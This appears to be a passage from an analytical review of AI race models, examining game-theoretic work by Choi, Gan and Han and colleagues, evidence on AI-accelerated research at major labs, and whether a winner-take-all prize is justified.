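| 100% | 0.225 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.175 |

If the winner gets 55% of the market, each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does. At 65%, each prefers to do what the other does, and Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both deploy early, a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 80%, each firm always does better by deploying early, and both end up with less than if they had waited. The firms' preferences change at 61% and 72%. So a race to the bottom does not require the winner to take everything, and in this example it can happen even when the loser keeps more than a quarter of the market.

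These thresholds depend on how similar the products are. If the two firms' risks were independent, the share would have to exceed 99% for deploying early to be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is because a firm with a safe product would often find that its rival's product was unsafe, and would have the market to itself without having rushed.

With imperfect tests, the opposite problem can appear, where neither firm deploys although both would be better off if both did. In one example, the products are still identical, but the chance that they are unsafe rises to 58%, a test catches only 80% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. If its rival deploys, a firm earns 0.189 by waiting and 0.130 by deploying too. If its rival waits, it earns 0.106 by waiting too and 0.071 by deploying alone. Both firms therefore wait, because each wants the other to find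 out whether the product is safe. If the first mover's share were 80%, both would deploy.

In this model, a stronger first-mover advantage therefore fixes one failure but causes another. But "better off" here refers to the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is generally best for neither firm to deploy early, unless later benefits count for much more than early ones.

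The motive to wait also depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which is realistic for many faulty products. But in the kind of disaster the 2013 model describes, nobody is left to benefit from the rival's experiment. The motive to wait is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition always speeds up deployment, but a weaker reason to doubt it for AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

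### Gan's attempt to measure the contest

None of these papers asks how much of the danger is due to the prize and how much to other things. Gan does. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The three labs put 5% of their computing power into safety research and divide the rest between capability research and customers. A lab's payoff is

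U = exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, and H is the hazard from all the labs added up over time. The second discounts the payoff according to the lab's arrival date T, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the third, B is what each surviving lab is worth, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize.

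Gan sets Π at three times B, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. This corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 in the 2013 model. A lead is not very decisive either, as the odds for a one-year head start showed. The model keeps the finish line but considerably relaxes the other two parts of "winner-take-all".

How fast the labs go depends on V, which Gan calls the value of a month. It is how much the cumulative hazard falls if the takeoff lasts one month longer. A lab deciding whether to arrive a month earlier compares these effects:

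- A month's head start raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. With the prize worth 3B and the lab's average stake worth 2B, that is a gain of 2.5%.
- Getting its payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25%.
- If only one of three labs speeds up, the total hazard rises by only a third as much as if all of them did, so the cost to the lab is V/3.

The gain and the cost are equal when V is three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. For N labs, the racing condition is

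V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is the sensitivity of the contest, 0.075 per month, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, here a half. Gan compares this hurdle with the ones that apply when part of the competition is missing.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff, months | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
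| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Under the common rule, all labs use the research share that maximises their joint payoff. They then have no reason to hurry for the prize, because one of them gets it whatever their speed. Without the contest, each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize whenever it arrives, but the lab still ignores much of the hazard it adds for everyone.

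Going from racing to the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs first start counting all the hazard from their own research, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

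The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply. The racing hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), where the 3 comes from ignoring other labs' share of the harm and the 2.5 comes from the contest. Removing either force eliminates most of the hurdle. The 91% figure is therefore correct for one order of removal, but it shouldn't be read as the contest's share of the result.

The 6% also depends on the labs being free to take nearly six years. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best possible result is 47%.

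### What the calibration assumes

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are the group's judgments about a scenario. Gan then fits κ to an imposed research share of 50%, and so attributes to the contest any part of that share that impatience and the ignored hazard don't explain.

By this calculation, the contest accounts for 94% of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle. The calculation uses no information about customers, profits or market shares. Gan says that the target largely determines the 94% figure, and that changing the size of the prize and refitting κ "cannot test it". The target determines the contest's share of the fall in risk less directly, because that share also depends on how risk responds when labs slow down.

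The fit also cannot separate the second and third parts of "winner-take-all", because the labs' choice depends only on the product κπ. Suppose the winner gets twice as much as a loser and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 6. The labs then race exactly as hard as if the winner got ten times as much and the head start multiplied the odds by 1.8. So even if we knew for certain that labs would choose 50%, we could not tell whether the prize is modest and speed helps a lot or the prize is large and speed helps much less.

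The results are sensitive to that product. Halving π while keeping κ the same lowers the research share to 8.4% and the risk to 49%. Halving κ has almost exactly the same effect. These figures are conditional predictions and are more informative than the 94%. If researchers could measure how much a head start is worth to an AI company, they could use the model to predict a speed and a risk.

A lab might also race because it thinks the danger is smaller than 75%. In Gan's calculations, when the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and coordination, and the average over both orders of removal is 44%. At 15%, removing the contest first closes only 35%. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the ignored hazard already push the labs past a 50% research share without the prize.

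Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, and Gan reasonably argues that the risk in that case should be higher. But a lab's decisions depend on its own estimate of the risk. If its leaders privately put the risk at 10%, they would race in this model even for a prize that had nothing to do with speed.

The fit fails for a different reason when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also leaves people exposed to dangerous AI for longer. The second effect is larger when the same total danger comes in fewer months. With a nine-month takeoff, the κ that satisfies the racing condition at 50% gives labs their worst payoff at 50%, and a lab would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

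Gan deals with this by keeping κ at 0.075, at which the labs put 95% of their computing power into research. So a failure to fit does not mean that the contest has stopped mattering. Still, the median forecasts Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months, and the calibration fails for part of that range. It also fails if a 12-month safety pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from using dangerous AI rather than from training stronger versions.

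### Open source, mergers and the White House accord

In Gan's model, open source would lead labs to choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone, so that lab would face the full hazard from the extra speed.

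This claim is about a different degree of openness from Bostrom's argument that openness makes developers more equal and the race closer, though the two seem to conflict. In the 2013 model, teams with nearly equal capabilities can still overtake each other by skimping on safety, and the first to finish gets everything. In Gan's ideal case, overtaking is impossible. Actual open-source releases are probably nearer to Bostrom's case. As Gan notes, a delay before publication gives a lab a head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

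Reducing the number of labs also lowers the risk in the baseline. With two labs, the research share is 11% and the risk is 53%. With four, the research share reaches its 95% limit and the risk is 81%. This supports the 2013 paper's advice to merge projects, but for a different reason. When there are more rivals, each lab has more labs to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total hazard. The baseline assumes that the total hazard stays constant as labs join, if they all go at the same speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, the contest's extra incentive to go faster peaks at three labs. Labs may then slow down when another joins, although total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

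If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise to have an internal team check that the controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord includes no penalties and does not limit speed.

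In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before from arriving early, but it could reduce the risk if it led labs to do more safety research. Gan calculates what would happen if all three labs put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%. They would also raise their capability research to use the remaining 75%, and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. The accord doesn't require labs to do more safety research, so the 53.6% figure is an illustration, not a forecast of the accord's effect.

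The claim that the accord leaves the race as fast as before does not depend on the fitted value of κ. It would hold for a large prize or a small one, because Gan assumes that audits have no effect on how much research a lab does. An auditor whose objections made a company postpone a training run would slow that company down, but the model does not include this effect.

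## Whether facts about AI support a winner-take-all prize

Gan chooses the size of the prize and the value of a head start without market evidence. Other writers point to facts that might help justify a winner-take-all prize, namely the use of AI in AI research, the low cost of copying software, and the money and data that early users bring. Each supports some part of "winner-take-all", but the single finish line is the hardest part to support.

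### Research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Applied to a race between labs, the argument goes like this:

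1. AI that is good enough at AI research makes that research faster.
2. The first lab to have such an AI therefore starts to improve faster than its rivals.
3. Its improved AI speeds up its research again before the rivals have reached the first step.
4. So a small lead at the first step becomes a very large one.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He thought this depended largely on how the length of the takeoff, AI's rise from human level to far beyond it, compares with the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts two weeks and the second project is three months behind, the first project finishes before the second one starts. If it lasts ten years with the same three-month gap, both projects are in the takeoff together for nearly all of that time.

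Many AI researchers find the first premise plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. But that forecast is about the world as a whole, so it does not show that one lab would pull away from another, as a race model requires.

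One lab's lead over another can grow in capability while staying the same length in time. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, and that AI makes each lab's research ten times faster once the lab reaches a certain level. In the three months before B reaches that level, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Then B speeds up too. The gap in capability stays at 30 months of progress at the old pace, but B still reaches each level only three months after A.

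A's lead decides the race only if A does something in those three months that B cannot undo, or if B fails to speed up later as A did. The argument from recursive improvement (AI helping to build its successors) establishes neither on its own. The gap is also smaller if B can learn from A. If each of A's discoveries reaches B within a month, A's lead can never exceed ten months of progress at the old pace.

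### Cheap copies

The second argument does not need AI to improve itself:

1. Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy costs only computing power.
2. An AI that can do a skilled person's job can therefore do as many such jobs at once as the developer's chips allow.
3. So the first lab to build one gains a large workforce immediately, whereas a firm that finds a brilliant employee gains one person.

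Something like this is already happening on a small scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes how its research staff use agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time isn't the same as useful work, since an agent can run for a whole workday without making progress.

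Because AI is easy to copy, the leader can put a better system to work everywhere at once, which supports a large gap between winning and losing. Easy copying gives much less reason to think that a small lead decides who wins. The second lab can copy its AI just as easily, and if it has twice as many chips as the leader, it can run twice as many copies when it develops a comparable system three months later.

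Rivals can also copy from the leader. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe several ways this happens, including distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A release can sometimes help rivals even when the developer says little about its methods. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which it released in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself gave competitors the valuable information, which was that the approach worked.

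### Users, data and revenue

The third argument is familiar from other technology markets:

1. The first lab with a good product attracts the most users.
2. Those users bring revenue and data, which the lab can use to improve the product.
3. The improved product attracts still more users.
4. So an early lead in the market grows until one company dominates it.

If customers stay with their current provider, a small early lead would be commercially decisive and leave the losers with little profit. The race would still have no final winner, because every new product gives the losers another chance.

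Evidence from 2025 mostly goes against a winner-take-all prize. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. OpenAI had a head start in users, data and money, but Anthropic's revenue grew faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, while OpenAI's rose from about $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025.

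Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product doesn't become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. Many customers switch between models according to price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether companies will find lasting ways to keep their customers.

The market is still very concentrated, with three companies taking 88% of the spending by Menlo's figures. Training a leading model is expensive enough to keep most firms out, so a prize for the top few is much easier to defend than a prize for one. Companies in such a market could still feel pressure to hurry. In Choi and colleagues' example, a race to the bottom was possible even when the loser kept over a quarter of the market.

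The table shows which parts of "winner-take-all" each argument would support if its premises were true.

| | Single finish line | Small lead decides | Winning far better than losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating research | Only if the leader can shut rivals out while it is ahead | If the takeoff is short compared with the gap, or rivals fail to speed up | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Cheap copies | No | No, since followers can copy too | Yes, if the leader has enough chips |
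| Users, data and revenue | No | In a market, if customers stay | Yes, in profits |

### How far apart the leading developers are

The gaps between AI developers narrowed during the period with the best public measurements, whereas they should have widened if leads were already growing by themselves. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Over about a year, the difference between the best and the tenth-best model fell from 11.9% to 5.4%. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of about three months.

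The leading labs' positions also change quickly. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). That article was published on November 30, and its title, which refers to Google's models, translates as "Why is Gemini suddenly good again?" One firm's verdict and one headline aren't measurements, but in a runaway race, a lab that had fallen behind should not have appeared to recover three months later.

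These comparisons cover publicly available models, and a lab may be further ahead internally. They also measure how people rate answers or how models score on tests, which may be a poor guide to how well a model can do research.

### What the labs report about AI doing AI research

The argument from self-accelerating research implies, more specifically, that the lab with the best AI will speed up more than its rivals. Three labs have published relevant evidence.

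By September 2026 OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In a second report, dated November 18, OpenAI (2026) estimated that the share of tasks agents finished without any help had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

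The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better agents may explain only part of that rise, since researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The interviews with OpenAI's researchers bear more directly on Good's argument, because the researchers said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

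The best evidence of an actual speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

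In October, Google's evidence pointed the other way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Then on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements may be compatible, because the article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do a lot of that without making the whole process much faster. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them, or an executive explaining a run of successful releases may have been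 less cautious than a safety report.

If Anthropic really worked at 1.9 times its old pace for a year while a rival stayed at its own old pace, Anthropic would gain nearly 11 months' worth of old-pace progress on that rival. It would keep gaining for as long as it stayed faster. But if the rival matched that speed after three months, Anthropic would gain less than three months' worth and then stop gaining. Nobody has published figures that distinguish these cases, because the labs measure different things and METR has not assessed the other labs in the same way.

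Observers disagree about where AI is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that fully recursive improvement may be less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can reliably complete with the task lengths OpenAI and Google see in their own work. At an 80% success rate, he finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

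Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon replace researchers. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, since agents that fail at long tasks can still save people a lot of time on short ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What close rivalry now says about later

According to Good's argument, labs will stay fairly close until AI can do much of the research, and then the leader will pull away. The small gap between labs now therefore doesn't rule out a winner-take-all prize.

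Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a lead will or won't become decisive after some threshold. They put the probability of close rivalry before the threshold at 80% if leads later become decisive, and 90% if they don't. Seeing close rivalry should then lower their estimate that leads become decisive from 50% to 47%. The observation does little to settle the question because close rivalry is likely in both cases.

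Close rivalry is better evidence of how much time the leader would have. If the gap between the top labs is around three months when the takeoff begins, anything that makes the lead permanent has to happen within about three months, unless the gap grows. In an 18-month takeoff like the one Gan assumes, the second lab would start when the first was a sixth of the way through. If the takeoff had six equal stages, the second lab would never be more than one stage behind.

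The close gap also makes the winner harder to predict, which could intensify the race. Dafoe describes competitive pressure as a slope, which suggests that extra effort can change a player's chances most when the players are nearly even. A close gap may therefore make corner-cutting more tempting even as it makes a decisive lead less likely.

It is uncertain whether there is a sharp threshold at all. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's central estimate in a private version of the same report was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's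 models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If the speed-up keeps arriving in small steps like these, current gaps between labs become more relevant, because they show how labs fare against each other while AI does a growing share of the work. If the gaps widened steadily as that share grew, that would support the winner-take-all premise much better than any argument made in advance.

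### No finish line, or a short one

The law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that AI development is a race at all. Their argument is mainly about the United States and China. They write that the space race had an end point, a flag on the Moon, while military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities with no fixed end. Weapons spread to other countries even before software made copying easy. The leader's progress can also help the follower by showing which methods work and providing something to copy or steal. They add that AI models in private companies' networked data centres are easier targets for spies than nuclear secrets in government facilities.

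Arbel and Tokson recognise that knowledge doesn't always leak. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, have lasted for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

That difference may shrink as AI research becomes more automated. OpenAI expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Rivals cannot copy a data centre as they can an algorithm, so a lead in computing power could last much longer than a lead in algorithms. That would be a reason to expect a lasting winner, but the winner would be whoever had the most chips and electricity. Arriving first, which most race models reward, would count for less.

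Arbel and Tokson argue that recursive improvement would produce a durable lead only if growth were exponential. They doubt it would be, because returns to technological effort usually diminish and because hardware and power are limited. If growth is not exponential, they expect competitors to catch up soon after those competitors' systems start improving themselves.

"Catch up" is ambiguous here. If two labs follow the same path three months apart, the follower stays three months behind whether growth is steady, exponential or faster. With steady growth, the leader's advantage shrinks relative to what both labs have. With exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. Hirshleifer's choice between a contest that rewards differences and one that rewards ratios matters to this dispute because, under steady growth, the same lead can be stable when measured as a difference and shrinking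 when measured as a ratio.

The main reply to the sceptics is that the lead doesn't need to last if the leader can do something permanent with it. Arbel and Tokson say the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it so severely that it submitted for good. This would end the race, but they consider it a moral abomination and say that anyone who means it by "winning the race" should say so openly.

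Rendall and colleagues collect arguments on both sides of whether a lead of a few months could be decisive. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them, and others think espionage would soon erase the advantage. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily reach them.

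The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, and it didn't turn this lead into permanent dominance. However, the American arsenal was small at first, and American leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union. A much more capable AI might make dominance easier or less bloody to achieve, and a different government might choose differently.

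The argument that a short lead would be decisive therefore depends on claims about war, nuclear deterrence and the willingness to use force, as well as claims about AI. The published models include none of these steps, so their single finish line is close to a stipulated premise. A large gap between winning and losing has better support and can fairly be called "derived". The claim that a small lead decides who wins falls in between, because the argument for it comes from features of AI but needs a fast takeoff or a rival that fails to speed up.

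The assumption of a finish line is even harder to defend for companies. A lab that gained the power to disable its rivals by force would have to deal with its own government first. The prize a company can expect is mostly a market, and the AI market in 2025 did not behave like one with a single winner.

### Believing in the prize

A race model can correctly predict developers' behaviour even if no winner-take-all prize exists. The payoffs in a game represent what the players think they will get, so developers who believe second place is worthless will act as the model predicts.

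In the earlier game between two labs, one lab's mistaken belief about the prize can leave both worse off. Suppose second place is worth 70, so that both labs can stay careful and average 85 each. If lab A wrongly believes second place is worth nothing, it expects to do better by being fast whatever lab B does. Lab B knows the true value, but its best response to a fast rival is to be fast too, so both average 68.

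In this example, one lab's belief in the prize is enough. Lab A doesn't even have to hold that belief, as long as Lab B expects A to act as if it did.

American officials often talk as if they believed in the prize. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and according to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has concluded that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Vice President JD Vance has warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI. Arbel and Tokson quote all three. Rendall and colleagues add President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme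 like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

These statements express different beliefs. Hegseth's is about how much a lead helps, and Vance's is about how bad losing would be. The Action Plan promises large benefits to the leader but doesn't rule out benefits for others. Only Trump's slogan comes close to saying that the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that does so might race for ordinary economic and military reasons, with a much smaller prize in mind than the one in the 2013 model.

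Public statements about the race don't always reflect what the speaker believes. Lobbyists have used the race with China to argue against state regulation of AI, and they can make that argument whether or not they believe in a finish line. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race can also give labs a convenient excuse for putting safety second.

Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. These calls are compatible with believing in a very large prize, because in the first version of the game between two labs, where second place was worth nothing, each lab would also have preferred that both be careful rather than both be fast, but each was fast anyway.

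A company's efforts to protect its lead may be more revealing. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Its stated reason was that rival developers could use these confidential details to speed up their own work. A company would have little reason to do this if it thought that leads were worthless or that rivals could not learn from what it published. The removal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic believes a lead is valuable and can be eroded by publishing such details, but it doesn't show that Anthropic thinks the winner takes all.

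### How race talk can start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examined belief in an AI race. They distinguished the dangers of a race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They argued that the description can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages the slow work of consulting people and dealing with risks, and because it may start a real race. They wanted researchers to help describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

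The game above shows one way this could happen. If officials in one country keep saying that they must win, officials in another have reason to expect that country to move fast, and their own best response may be to move fast too. Arbel and Tokson call this process a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look aggressive to the other. Each round of investment then becomes evidence that the race was real.

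The argument is hard to test, because a real prize would also lead governments to talk about a race and spend money on it, but China's behaviour is a partial check. American officials and advisers have talked about racing China to very powerful AI since at least 2024, yet Rendall and colleagues judge in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". So two years of such talk have not been enough to create that race. The talk may still have made it more likely, and has given Chinese officials plenty of reason to expect the United States to go fast.

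## How the models tie safety to speed, and on what grounds

Every AI race model needs a premise that ties safety to speed, because otherwise nobody would gain by neglecting safety. In the 2013 model, the premise was a one-for-one exchange between safety and score. Later papers give reasons for the premise and formulate it in different ways. Careful teams may move more slowly, safety and speed may compete for the same budget, or developers may have to wait until they understand what they have built. The choice of formulation matters most if safety work has benefits of its own.

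### Careful teams move more slowly

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with W steps. A safe team completes one step per round and an unsafe team completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish gets a large prize B, and teams that finish together share it. The teams also divide a smaller income b each round, and a safe team spends c per round on precautions. A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

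In a short race, the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. Suppose it is worth 100 per round to a safe team that wins alone. If s = 1.5, an unsafe team finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize is worth 150 per round to it. These are a team's average payoffs per round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team unsafe | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

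Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p_r), which means the risk p_r must be above 0.33. For any s, this threshold is 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues model the teams' choices with a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against that mix, a safe team averages 25 and an unsafe team averages 112.5 × (1 − p_r), so safe behaviour spreads more easily if the risk is above 0.78. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), where the 3 is the ratio of the prizes each type of team wins against one safe and one unsafe rival. An unsafe team wins a whole prize from the safe rival and half a prize from the unsafe one, while a safe team wins half a prize from the safe rival and nothing from the unsafe one.

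The two thresholds divide races into three zones:

- **Innovation zone (risk below 0.33):** developers are unsafe, and they earn more than they would if they were all safe.
- **Dilemma zone (0.33 to 0.78):** developers would earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.
- **Compliance zone (above 0.78):** safe behaviour spreads, and developers earn more that way.

At a risk of 0.6, for example, an unsafe team gets 60 against a safe rival, more than the 50 it would get by being safe, so every team ends up unsafe and gets 30. Han and colleagues recommend regulation against unsafe development only in the dilemma zone. That zone grows with the number of competitors, and with five teams in each race it extends to a risk of 0.94, because one unsafe team can beat any number of safe ones.

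They also include conditionally safe developers, who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This kind of retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it makes no difference in the short race, because by the time these developers retaliate, their rival has a one-round lead, which is enough to win the whole prize.

### What the thresholds depend on

Han and colleagues justify the speed penalty by saying that meeting safety requirements and getting ethical approval take time and effort. That is plausible, but it is just as true of medicines or bridges, and it gives no value for s. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) extend the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, where they call s a "free parameter" and try values from 1 to 5. There is therefore a brief argument that the penalty exists, but its size is assumed.

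Changing the value of s can reverse the model's policy implications. Suppose the risk of a setback is 50%. If s = 1.5, the race is in the dilemma zone and a regulator should restrain unsafe developers. If s = 2.5, the innovation zone covers risks up to 60%, so the same regulation would make developers worse off.

The innovation zone also depends on how one counts payoffs. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe teams but risk losing it. They can do better only because Han and colleagues divide payoffs by the number of rounds, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if the teams can go straight on to another race of the same kind, or if delay does great harm. It is harder to justify if a team can win the prize only once. If one counts payoffs per race instead, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above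 zero. The innovation zone then disappears, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67 whatever the value of s.

In this model, the upper threshold depends more on the winner-take-all prize than on the speed penalty. If unsafe teams are only 1% faster, the threshold is still 0.67, because even a tiny lead wins everything. If they are no faster, the teams tie and the threshold falls to zero. A contest success function that gave small leads a small effect would remove the jump between these two cases.

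*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behave in a race with this kind of trade-off. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made them more likely to choose it, and being ahead made them less likely. The rules give unsafe development its advantage, as they do in the similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

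### Long races and uneven networks

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that teams care about their income in each round. Han and colleagues set the income that two teams split each round at b = 4 and the cost of a team's precautions at c = 1. Two safe teams then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 × (1 − p_r) each. If nobody monitors them, both do better by being unsafe when the risk p_r is below 50%. Speed has no effect on this threshold, because the drawback of safety is now the money spent on precautions rather than the time lost.

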